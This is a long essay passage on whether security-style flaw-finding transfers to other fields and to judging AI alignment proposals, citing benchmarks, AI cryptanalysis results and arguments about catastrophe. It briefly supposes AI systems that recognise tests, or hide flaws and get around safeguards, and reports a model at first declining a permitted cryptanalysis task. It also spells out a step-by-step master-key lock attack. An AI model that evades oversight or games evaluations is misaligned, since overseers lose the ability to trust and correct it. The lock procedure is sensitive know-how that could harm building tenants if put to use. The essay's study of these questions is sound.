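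*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that ordinary language lessons could introduce millions of American students to security thinking, partly through features of language itself. The proposal has no measured results so far.

To test transfer properly, a teacher would need to assign students at random to a security course or an equally demanding course in another subject. Some months later, someone who didn't know which course each student had taken would ask them all to evaluate an unfamiliar kind of system, such as a voting procedure or an insurance contract, with known flaws and some sound parts. None of the teaching efforts described here did this, so they provide no good evidence about whether the habit carries over to fields outside computer security.

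### Locks, psychics and image classifiers

The best evidence for transfer comes from people who took an attacker's way of thinking into a new field and found flaws there. One of Schneier's readers gave the example of James Randi, a stage magician who exposed people claiming psychic powers. Randi could see gaps in test conditions that seemed secure to others, and when he closed the gaps, the claimed powers disappeared. The reader had trained as a researcher and learned to question results, but didn't quite have this ability and envied it.

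Randi's success shows how much an outsider can add. But he was a conjuror, and the psychics were using conjuring tricks, so he needed to recognise nearly the same things in the laboratory as in a theatre.

Matt Blaze's work on locks is a clearer case of security reasoning in a new field. In 2003 Blaze, a cryptographer, published an analysis of lock systems in which each tenant's key opens one door and a master key opens every door in the building. He showed how a tenant could work out the master key from their own key, the lock it opened and a few blank keys.

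A typical lock has a row of pins, and a key opens it by lifting each pin to the right height. The depth of each cut in the key determines how high it lifts that pin. In a master-keyed lock, each pin has two heights that work, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. Nothing in the lock requires all the cuts to come from the same key, so a key with five of the tenant's cuts and one of the master's will also open the door.

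The tenant can therefore copy their own key and change only the first cut, trying the other depths one at a time. If an altered key opens the lock, the tenant has found the master's cut at that position. If none does, the master has the same cut there as the tenant's key. The tenant then repeats this for each remaining position. With six pins and seven possible depths, there are $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possible keys, but this attack needs at most 6 × 6 = 36 tries. It also needs only about six blanks, because the tenant can begin with a shallow cut and file it deeper after each failure.

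The lock has the same weakness as the machine that checks a password one character at a time. An attacker can test each part of a guess separately, so the possibilities for each part add up instead of multiplying. A cryptographer would recognise the pattern immediately once someone had explained how the lock works.

Blaze, a cryptographer, had to learn from others or work out for himself how master-keyed locks combine the cuts of the master key with those of the individual key, where to get blanks, and how precisely to file them. He also tried the attack on real locks. After he published it, he heard that some people who worked with locks had already known it. Long experience with locks can therefore lead to the same discovery without any cryptography, although Blaze was the one who published it with a full analysis.

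Computer-security researchers later had a similar success with programs that recognise images. An attacker can often make such a program mistake one object for another by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Machine-learning researchers published many defences against this. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who came from computer security, got past ten published methods for detecting altered images.

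The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. An attacker usually finds a harmful change by calculating how a small adjustment to each pixel would affect the program's answer, then adjusting all the pixels in the most damaging direction. The researchers found that seven of the nine defences worked mainly by disrupting this calculation. For example, if a defence first rounds off the pixel values, most tiny adjustments have no effect, so the calculation gives the attacker no direction to follow. But the harmful images still exist, and an attacker can ignore the rounding step when calculating the direction, then test the resulting image on the real program. With this and similar methods, the three researchers completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other. Researchers have since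 broken many more published defences, often by designing an attack for each one.

The security habit seems to have been useful here. The designers had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks, while the critics asked what an attacker who knew about the defence would do. Similarly, a cipher that its inventor can't break may still be breakable by someone else.

The critics may have relied on their knowledge of neural networks rather than a general intuition, since they knew the mathematics well and had experimented extensively. The problem also already had the form of a security problem, with an attacker, a defender and a clear definition of a successful attack. That makes it closer to computer security than the problem of judging which goals an AI system will acquire.

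Both Blaze and the image researchers could also test their ideas. Blaze, for example, could see whether a key turned. If only one hunch in 20 is right, someone who can test all 20 will still find the flaw, and readers of the published attack won't hear about the other 19. These successes therefore show that attackers' methods can work in a new field, but they are much weaker evidence that an attacker's untested judgment is reliable there.

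We also hear about these cases because they worked. Suppose 200 security experts each spend a year on an unfamiliar subject, and ten of them find something important. Those ten stories would be enough for an essay on how well the security mindset carries over to other fields, even though the success rate was only 5%. To know whether security training had helped, we would also need to know how many people without it found equally important flaws after a year on the same subjects, and nobody seems to have collected such figures.

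### What AI systems found in 2026

AI systems provide a newer comparison. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for digitally signing messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the flaw. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

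HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but they hadn't established whether this could be done for HAWK. The model found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they are much weaker than their designers thought.

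The researcher working with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The model did draw on knowledge of the field, since it began with a long review of the published research. Cryptographer Matthew Green emphasised in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, it came from applying well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before.

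This is some evidence that a flaw experts miss doesn't always take a rare kind of mind to find. HAWK's reviewers were the sort of people we would expect to have the security mindset, yet they missed something that a patient search through known ideas could find. The model nearly missed it too. One of the two copies investigating the crucial idea rejected it as infeasible before the other worked out how to use it.

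Anthropic's second result also shows how much persistence matters. Another researcher asked the model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model made no serious attempt, treating such a well-studied cipher as having nothing left to find. After the researcher sent a few messages telling it to aim for new and difficult ideas, it eventually found a way to make the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to use, and the full cipher has at least ten rounds. The model evidently already had the ability but needed encouragement to use it, much as the people who knew the fortress story needed a hint to apply it.

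The same model also improved attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers, and other AI systems have done well at finding ways into networks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network. The network's design had been through a security review, and nobody had deliberately built a way into it. Both OpenAI models broke in when their safeguards against hacking were switched off.

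Strong models have done much worse with proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that the best model they tested agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time about which of two proposals was better. Other researchers agreed with them about 77% of the time, and a coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

The two tasks differed in so many ways besides their subject that we can't tell how much of the gap comes from that change. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that finding flaws in ciphers and judging alignment work are separate abilities, so that a person could also have the first without the second, though it does fit that idea.

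The largest difference was effort. Mythos Preview had 60 hours to read, experiment and discard bad ideas about a single scheme, HAWK. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the human researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which wouldn't be enough time for a cryptographer to break HAWK. The reader also noted that the model seemed to do very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models differed too, as the best one in the *TASTE* comparison was Claude Fable 5.

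The tasks also differed in how answers could be checked. The model could test a suspected break of HAWK by writing a program to recover a key. The program did recover one within hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. The safety proposals had no such test, so answers were scored against other researchers' preferences. A model that disagreed with those researchers might have misjudged the proposals or might have had different priorities. Nobody had confirmed that the less popular proposal contained a flaw, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown skill at finding flaws.

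Green thinks that checking is now the main difficulty within cryptography too. He finds models better at producing results that merely look real than at producing real ones. The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it. The AES attack was too slow to run. The model discovered it in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. So even within one field, people can have much more evidence for one of a model's results than for another.

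Any AI system is also an imperfect guide to human abilities. Those abilities tend to go together, so a good cryptographer is likely to be better than average at many unrelated tasks. An AI system's strengths depend on what its developers trained it to do, and it is easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For that reason alone, a model may be excellent at attacking ciphers and poor at weighing research plans, while a person who had spent years on both might show no such gap.

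## Can anyone tell who judges alignment proposals well?

Models learn best from answers that somebody can check, and human intuition seems to depend on something similar. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuition often succeeded. When the two psychologists compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed about when to trust expert intuition, despite their opposite views of it. The environment has to be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expert judgment develops only under particular conditions.

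### When to trust a hunch

In one study of intensive care for newborns, nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which cues they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Hospitals then used the cues to train new nurses.

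So an expert can be right without being able to explain why. But the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Their story also suggests that researchers could interview Yudkowsky and other critics about one rejected proposal at a time before calling a critic's ability unteachable, as he came close to doing in *AGI Ruin*.

A critic's confidence is a poor substitute for that kind of experience. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could foresee how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels.

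Cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers, meets their conditions fairly well. The mathematics stays the same, and an analyst who suspects a weakness can often test it. Feedback on a judgment that a design is safe comes much more slowly. For example, it took 17 years for anyone to find the flaw in Needham's three-message protocol. We should therefore trust an experienced analyst's sense of where to attack more than their sense that a design is safe.

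Experiments on today's AI models also give quick feedback, because a researcher can train a model to be less deceptive and soon measure whether it worked. But the feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A model that has only learned to recognise tests could similarly mislead alignment researchers.

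People who judge proposals to align superhuman AI get no feedback on the final result. Some regularities may predict which proposals will fail, but nobody has been able to learn them from cases. A critic can still reason from a definition, as Hay did with AIXI, or borrow intuitions from present-day models. Borrowing them is risky because professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Neither the professionals nor the people observing them can easily tell where the skill ends.

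None of this rules out rare talent. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't see on their own, but the weaker players could see that Fischer or Kasparov was right once someone led them through the reasoning. A word puzzle works the same way: few people can quickly find a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky". If fatal flaws in alignment proposals are like this, a gifted critic should be able to convince capable colleagues, even those who would never have found the flaws themselves.

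### How far do alignment researchers agree?

To build their TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues first had to find out whether experienced researchers agreed about which proposals were good. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as why defences that do well in tests keep failing against new attacks. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, making 135.

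Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals in sets of three, with four researchers reading each set. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve this overall, and afterwards a researcher agreed with people from the other discussion pair 49% of the time. But agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident, compared with 42% for medium confidence and 46% for weak. Strong confidence was therefore some guide to whether other people would share a judgment, but not to whether the judgment was right.

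Recordings of the discussions showed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. The largest share, 23%, came from different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. A critic's unusual foresight would probably show in this last group, but the study had no experimental results to show who was right.

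For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement by about 15 percentage points. One proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten, which left 92 pairs.

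To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time, or 83% when they counted only the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

Since coin tosses would match half the answers, 77% covers about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

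$$\frac{77-50}{100-50} = 54\%.$$

The best model's 60% covers 20% of the distance from 50% to 100%. The researchers' original 53%, from before any discussion or selection of pairs, covers 6%. The 77% therefore measures researchers' agreement on pairs chosen partly because people tend to agree about them. Agreement on an unselected set of proposals would probably be lower.

### Agreement isn't accuracy

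Suppose one proposal in every pair is better. When two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right, but when they agree, both could be right or both wrong. If they agree 77% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 23/2 = 11.5% to 77 + 23/2 = 88.5%. The low figure is implausible, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. Researchers who trained in the same places and read the same papers might well share some mistakes.

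This limits what TASTE can reveal about rare critics. If only one researcher saw a fatal flaw in a popular proposal, measured agreement would fall, just as it would if that researcher had misread the proposal. Selecting pairs for high agreement also tends to remove the cases where a rare insight would matter.

The models' scores are hard to interpret too. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed on 92 independent pairs, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average, which is what Claude Fable 5 scored. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort reasoning. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On such pairs, models tended to favour the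 proposal that answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that.

The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. The lowest got about 41%, which may just be bad luck with so few pairs. TASTE provides little evidence that most models share researchers' preferences, and it doesn't measure whose preferences are better.

Employers have the same difficulty when they choose people. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, gave some applicants for its summer 2026 programme a test in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with mentors' later decisions. Applicants whom a mentor ranked for a place outscored applicants whom no mentor ranked in about 63% of pairings. Mentors seem to have seen the test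 results, so the results may have influenced their rankings. And 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the group it rated best. Even if the test had predicted the rankings perfectly, that would only have shown that it identified the applicants mentors wanted.

### When experiments decide

Other studies score ideas by whether they work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

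For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had passed 60% of the tests, the agents would have raised that to 94% and the humans to 68%. The agents reached their result by repeated testing, so it doesn't show that they could have picked the best method in advance. In an earlier Anthropic study, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on training a model from imperfect labels. They improved on a method that people had tuned, and closed 97% of the gap between that kind of training and training on correct labels.

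*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared people and AI models on the same eight research problems. Participants designed experiments and were rated on how little computing they needed to reach a given score. A separate AI system wrote the code for the models being tested, so that programming skill wouldn't decide their results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test measures skill at learning from results as they arrive, which a critic of an untried proposal can't use.

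People do much worse when they have to predict the results. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed 25 experts pairs of ideas from research on language models and asked which would do better on standard tests. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. All the ideas came from research papers, so the obviously bad ones had probably already dropped out. Still, these experts worked in a field with plenty of feedback. In the same year Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an AI or a person. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher before the projects began, but that advantage disappeared once they could see the results.

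These results make it harder to assume that experienced researchers can foresee which alignment methods will work. A few may still be able to, since some people could have done much better than the 48.9% average. An easy way to look for them would be to ask researchers to predict the results before each new study like Chen's, and record how accurate each person is.

### How often do people reject sound plans?

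*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to fault-finding. It used papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed so that only the hypothesis and planned experiments remained. Reviewers had scored the full papers for soundness. The study tested whether 12 AI models could tell 641 plans with high scores from 458 with low ones.

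With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74% of the low-scoring plans on average. When told to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the low-scoring plans but also rejected 64% of the high-scoring ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 plans.

The strict instructions resemble the advice in *AI safety mindset* to presume that a proposal is flawed. They made the models' rejections less informative. With ordinary instructions, the models rejected 26% of low-scoring plans and 8% of high-scoring ones, so they were about 3.2 times as likely to reject a low-scoring plan. With the strict instructions, that ratio fell to about 1.3. Their approvals became somewhat more informative, which could justify the less informative rejections if approving a bad plan is very dangerous.

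The study also provides some rare evidence about how often people reject sound plans. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results or the reviewers' scores. The published figures imply that they rejected 191 of the 208 plans that reviewers had scored low and 50 of the 119 scored high, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to reject a low-scoring plan as a high-scoring one. Some of those 50 rejections may have been right, because good results could have made the reviewers too generous. But if the reviewers were mostly right, people who see only a plan reject a lot of sound work. Only one researcher judged each plan, so we can't tell whether any of the 12 saw flaws that the others would have missed.

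### A study that would test the claim

None of these studies tests whether a few people can repeatedly see fatal flaws that their peers miss. Someone could test this with about 100 proposals small enough to try on current models. The organisers would run 80 of them in advance, confirm that 40 work and 40 fail, and keep the results secret. The 40 that work would be unpublished methods, and the 40 that fail would be similar methods with a planted flaw, such as a reward that a model can earn by hiding its mistakes.

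The planted flaws would have to be subtle. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 high-scoring plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so catching flaws that obvious wouldn't identify a gifted critic. Organisers can also plant only flaws they have thought of, so the last 20 proposals would be ideas nobody had tried. The organisers would run those experiments after the critics had given their verdicts.

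Before the study began, alignment researchers would nominate ten people they thought unusually good at finding flaws. The organisers would add 40 others with similar experience. An editor would rewrite the proposals in one style and remove the names, so that nobody could judge an idea by its author. Each participant would work alone, with equal time, and write down the probability that each proposal would fail and specifically how. Judges who knew the planted flaws, but not who had written each objection, would decide which objections had identified one.

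The organisers should score the probabilities with a rule that penalises false alarms. A common one is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of failure and $o$ is 1 if the proposal fails and 0 if it works. Lower scores are better. On the 80 proposals with known results, a critic who always said 95% would average about 0.45, while one who always said 50% would average 0.25. The organisers should also tell everyone that about half of these proposals work, because otherwise a critic used to seeing mostly bad proposals would lose points for a reasonable expectation.

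The flaws that nearly everyone missed would be the most informative. Suppose only 5% of participants found each of 20 planted flaws. If luck alone decided who found them, each person would find one on average, and there would be less than a 2% chance that any of the 50 participants would find six or more. Someone who found six, without raising as many objections to the sound proposals, would probably have real ability. If the nominated critics did no better than the others, that would be evidence against their reputations, and perhaps against the field's ability to recognise skill.

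The organisers could then show each objection to participants who hadn't thought of it. If they accepted the real flaws and rejected the imaginary ones, Graham's design paradox would be much less of an obstacle, because ordinary researchers could recognise a good critic by checking the critic's reasons. If they found both kinds equally convincing, persuading colleagues would be poor evidence of a critic's skill.

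In a further test, critics could see how methods performed on a small model and predict which would fail on a larger one. Chen and colleagues found that their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. Correct predictions would be some evidence of the foresight that superhuman AI requires, though the change to superhuman AI is much bigger than a fivefold increase in model size.

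The main study would take 10,000 hours if 50 people each spent two hours on each of 100 proposals. At $100 an hour, it would cost $1 million, which is a lot for an academic experiment but little for a large AI company that has to decide whose warnings to follow.

### Paying people to find flaws

Ordinary research gives people little reason to build this kind of record, because critics get less credit than builders. Breaking a proposal also seems unimpressive if everyone already expects proposals to fail. Computer security has public rankings of the people who find the most bugs, and alignment researchers could copy them. They could also list how long each proposal has survived, provided they included how many hours people had spent attacking it, since a proposal nobody has read will survive indefinitely.

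Bounties, which elspood suggested raising over time, could get people to do that work if they are large enough. If finding a flaw takes a month of work worth $15,000 and has a 20% chance of success, the bounty has to exceed $75,000 before the attempt pays on average. If several good attempts fail and the chance falls to 5%, it has to exceed $300,000. An unclaimed $1,000 bounty is therefore very weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

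Someone also has to decide when to pay. A software company can check an attack by running it, but a panel judging a claim about superhuman AI may have only its own opinions to go on. The sponsor could avoid some disputes by asking the author to list the proposal's assumptions, then paying anyone who disproves one mathematically or with an experiment on an existing model. This would leave out some of the most important objections, which the sponsor would still need to pay people to investigate.

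A bounty also pays critics for finding real flaws without penalizing false alarms. In Parker and colleagues' contests, the software rejected more than half of the bug reports, but a person would take much longer to reject a bad argument about alignment. Requiring a small deposit, which critics lose if their claim fails, would discourage careless claims. The sponsor could also pay for accurate probabilities, so that critics could earn money by correctly predicting that a proposal will work.

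Inside a research team, people who object can lose goodwill even when money isn't involved. Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then each person reads some out, starting with the leader. Since everyone is expected to criticize the plan, people who had kept quiet about their doubts should find it easier to raise them. But a team that assumes failure will think of reasons for it even when the plan is sound, so the team still has to check those reasons.

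## Does skill at finding flaws support a high probability of catastrophe?

A study like the one with 100 proposals might identify a critic who is right nine times in ten when they call an alignment proposal fatally flawed. If that critic also believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, their record is a good reason to trust them when they call a proposal fatally flawed. It is a much weaker reason to trust their prediction of catastrophe, because a proposal can fail without causing one.

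### From a flaw to a catastrophe

For one flawed proposal to end in catastrophe, five things have to be true:

- The flaw is real.
- Something triggers it when developers use the proposal on a powerful system.
- Nobody repairs it in time.
- No other safeguard prevents the harm.
- No better proposal replaces it first.

If we estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, we can multiply them. With invented figures,

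$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 9\%.$$

If the critic were infallible, the first figure would rise from 0.9 to 1, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from about 9% to 10.5%. Keeping the first figure at 0.9 and raising each of the other four to 0.95 would raise the probability to 73%. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe can therefore be about steps where the critic has no track record.

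Multiplying probabilities can also understate a danger, because people tend to forget that the later steps depend on the earlier ones. An AI system clever enough to exploit a flaw may also be clever enough to hide it and get around the other safeguards. If we think each of the last three steps is 90% likely once the flaw has been triggered, the product is 46%.

Skill at finding flaws is most directly relevant to the first step. Hay's objection to AIXI describes a real flaw, but the flaw has never hurt anyone because no machine can run AIXI.

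Whether something triggers a flaw depends partly on whether anything is looking for it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* draws the same distinction as Pope. Even a rare gap is dangerous if a misaligned AI is searching for it, but gradient descent isn't searching for harmful systems, so the risk in training depends on how common they are. Showing that a training method could produce a dangerous system doesn't show how often it would.

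The chance of a timely repair depends on how fast AI improves and whether the flaw appears while the system is still weak. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, while rejecting the idea that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then. He argued that Yudkowsky often confuses these two claims. He also expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, in which case nothing would force them to finish the repairs.

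In the LessWrong discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the original post argued that methods for aligning GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need to get safely from each model to the next. One commenter replied that such fixes help for a while, as a wall keeps out a burglar until he learns to climb it. Another reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Finding another flaw in a proposal wouldn't settle whether takeoff will be slow.

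A critic can examine other safeguards one at a time, but the critic also has to know whether they fail together, as Amber's seven keys did. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls this a crucial question for AI safety, because researchers increasingly plan to rely on several imperfect safeguards at once.

The last step is a forecast about other people's work. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often objected to one way of carrying out a research idea, when the question was whether any future researcher could find a way that worked. For example, MIRI failed to find a precise formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. Christiano considered this only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, since MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

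### Ten proposals and one cause

A pessimist can fairly answer that they have looked at many proposals and expect them all to fail. If each of ten proposals has a 90% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If a critic gives each of ten proposals a 90% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one proposal works. If a single cause determines whether all ten fail, that chance is only 10%. The critic's judgments of individual proposals are the same in both cases, so they don't determine how likely it is that every proposal fails.

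Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the chance that some common obstacle defeats every proposal, and let $q$ be the chance that a given proposal fails anyway if there is no such obstacle. If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that all $n$ proposals fail is

$$c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

In every row below, each proposal taken alone has a 90% chance of failing.

| Chance of a common obstacle | Chance a proposal fails without one | All ten fail | All fifty fail |
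|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

As researchers try more proposals, the chance that all of them fail falls towards the chance of a common obstacle. To be 90% sure that all ten proposals would fail, a pessimist who doesn't believe in a common obstacle would have to think each was about 99% likely to fail. Having fewer proposals would also help the pessimist's case. With only three, each with an independent 90% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is 73%. One commenter in the 2026 discussion thought there weren't many concrete proposals for superintelligent systems without known catastrophic flaws.

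Soares makes the best-developed argument for a common obstacle in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects AI to take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once human abilities took off, largely through culture, people invented birth control.

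Soares applied this to one plan after another. One plan is to train an AI to be truthful, so that developers can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares asked what would keep it truthful after the turn. Another is to train a second system to read out what the first has learned. Soares expected the first system to develop concepts that the second couldn't interpret, just when the readings mattered most. A third plan is to divide AI into narrow services. He thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include one powerful enough to pose the same problem again. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood some of the plans.

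This kind of argument can be very strong. A physicist can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine, including one nobody has drawn yet, without finding the faulty part, because it would violate the conservation of energy. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a critic who understands it could dismiss many alignment proposals just as quickly, and the people who proposed them might think the critic was only being stubborn.

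But physicists have tested the conservation of energy for well over a century, whereas the sharp left turn is a prediction. One alignment researcher replied that the plans they favoured mostly didn't address it because they thought it was unlikely. Christiano saw no reason for developers to make one big leap when they could keep training a system as it gradually became more intelligent. He also preferred a comparison with animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, but that the breeding could plausibly fail far beyond it. On that comparison, the sharp left turn might still happen, but later, with more time to prepare.

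Dung and Mai provide some support for the idea of a common cause without assuming a sudden leap. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Training on AI feedback and training a strong system with a weaker supervisor were vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of those six. Six of the seven techniques could fail if systems generalised from their alignment training in dangerous ways, which is close to what Soares fears.

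However, the researchers called their analysis exploratory, and they counted a condition if it gave a technique any non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share a condition may not usually fail together. They also identified debate and representation engineering as a promising combination. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together, they might cover nearly everything on the list except dangerous generalisation, if developers can combine them successfully.

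Even if the proposals' failures have no common cause, one sound proposal among ten helps only if developers use it. If they can't tell which one works and choose at random, they have a 90% chance of choosing a bad one. They could use several at once, but some of the techniques don't combine well. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, avoids most of the shared weaknesses. But Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to build something else. A pessimist can expect developers to choose badly without assuming a common technical obstacle, but justifying that expectation requires knowing a good deal about companies.

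### Preparing for the worst case

Many researchers assume the worst case when they design something, even though they don't expect it to happen. The inventors of public key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that cryptographers don't believe someone is always listening. They assume this because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in easier cases.

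In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects an alignment method if he can find any plausible story in which it fails. This is a rule for deciding what to guard against in a design, rather than a forecast of what will happen. He described one such failure as "far from certain" and said it might take a long time to happen. If he rejected 100 methods this way, we still couldn't work out how often any of them would fail in practice.

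Someone may even concentrate on bad scenarios because they think catastrophe is fairly unlikely. On the logistic curve that Coral described, a small amount of progress raises the chance of success $p$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the chance of success is 99%, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the first case. A researcher who thinks things will probably go well may sensibly spend all their time on the less likely worlds where the outcome is in doubt, and give colleagues the impression that they expect disaster.

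Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft of the essay, suggested separating two questions: when should we believe that things will go badly, and when should we work on the cases where they do? A listener can ask a pessimistic critic both questions.

### When known weaknesses do little harm

In some fields, such as payment fraud prevention, people know about serious weaknesses and live with them. In the comments under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy wrote that at least some identity thieves probably have most people's credit card details, and that fraud prevention could be quite dysfunctional even at large, famous companies. Yet the reader had almost never heard of anyone in their social circle losing more than $1,000, and banks can reimburse such losses.

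The reader thought companies might be making a sensible choice by tolerating some fraud. Losses 100 times as large would put them out of business, but this seemed unlikely, and actual losses were a tiny fraction of their yearly costs. A company that loses $1 million a year to fraud shouldn't spend $5 million a year to prevent it, even if a security expert can list 50 real weaknesses in its system. The reader argued that if every such weakness were as dangerous as security experts imply, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

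That was in 2017, and the financial system hasn't collapsed from card fraud. The argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a list of weaknesses as a forecast of catastrophe.

Another reader replied that small holes might unexpectedly grow, and suggested looking at the worst known cases to see how large the losses could get. The first reader's argument holds only if fraudsters don't suddenly become more numerous or powerful, and if banks can spot fraud and refund customers. In the dialogue, Coral similarly says she would worry less about the drone company if its drones carried only a little of its cash, if it could always reimburse customers for a day's losses, and if it checked paper receipts every day. Amber admits that the company meets none of these conditions.

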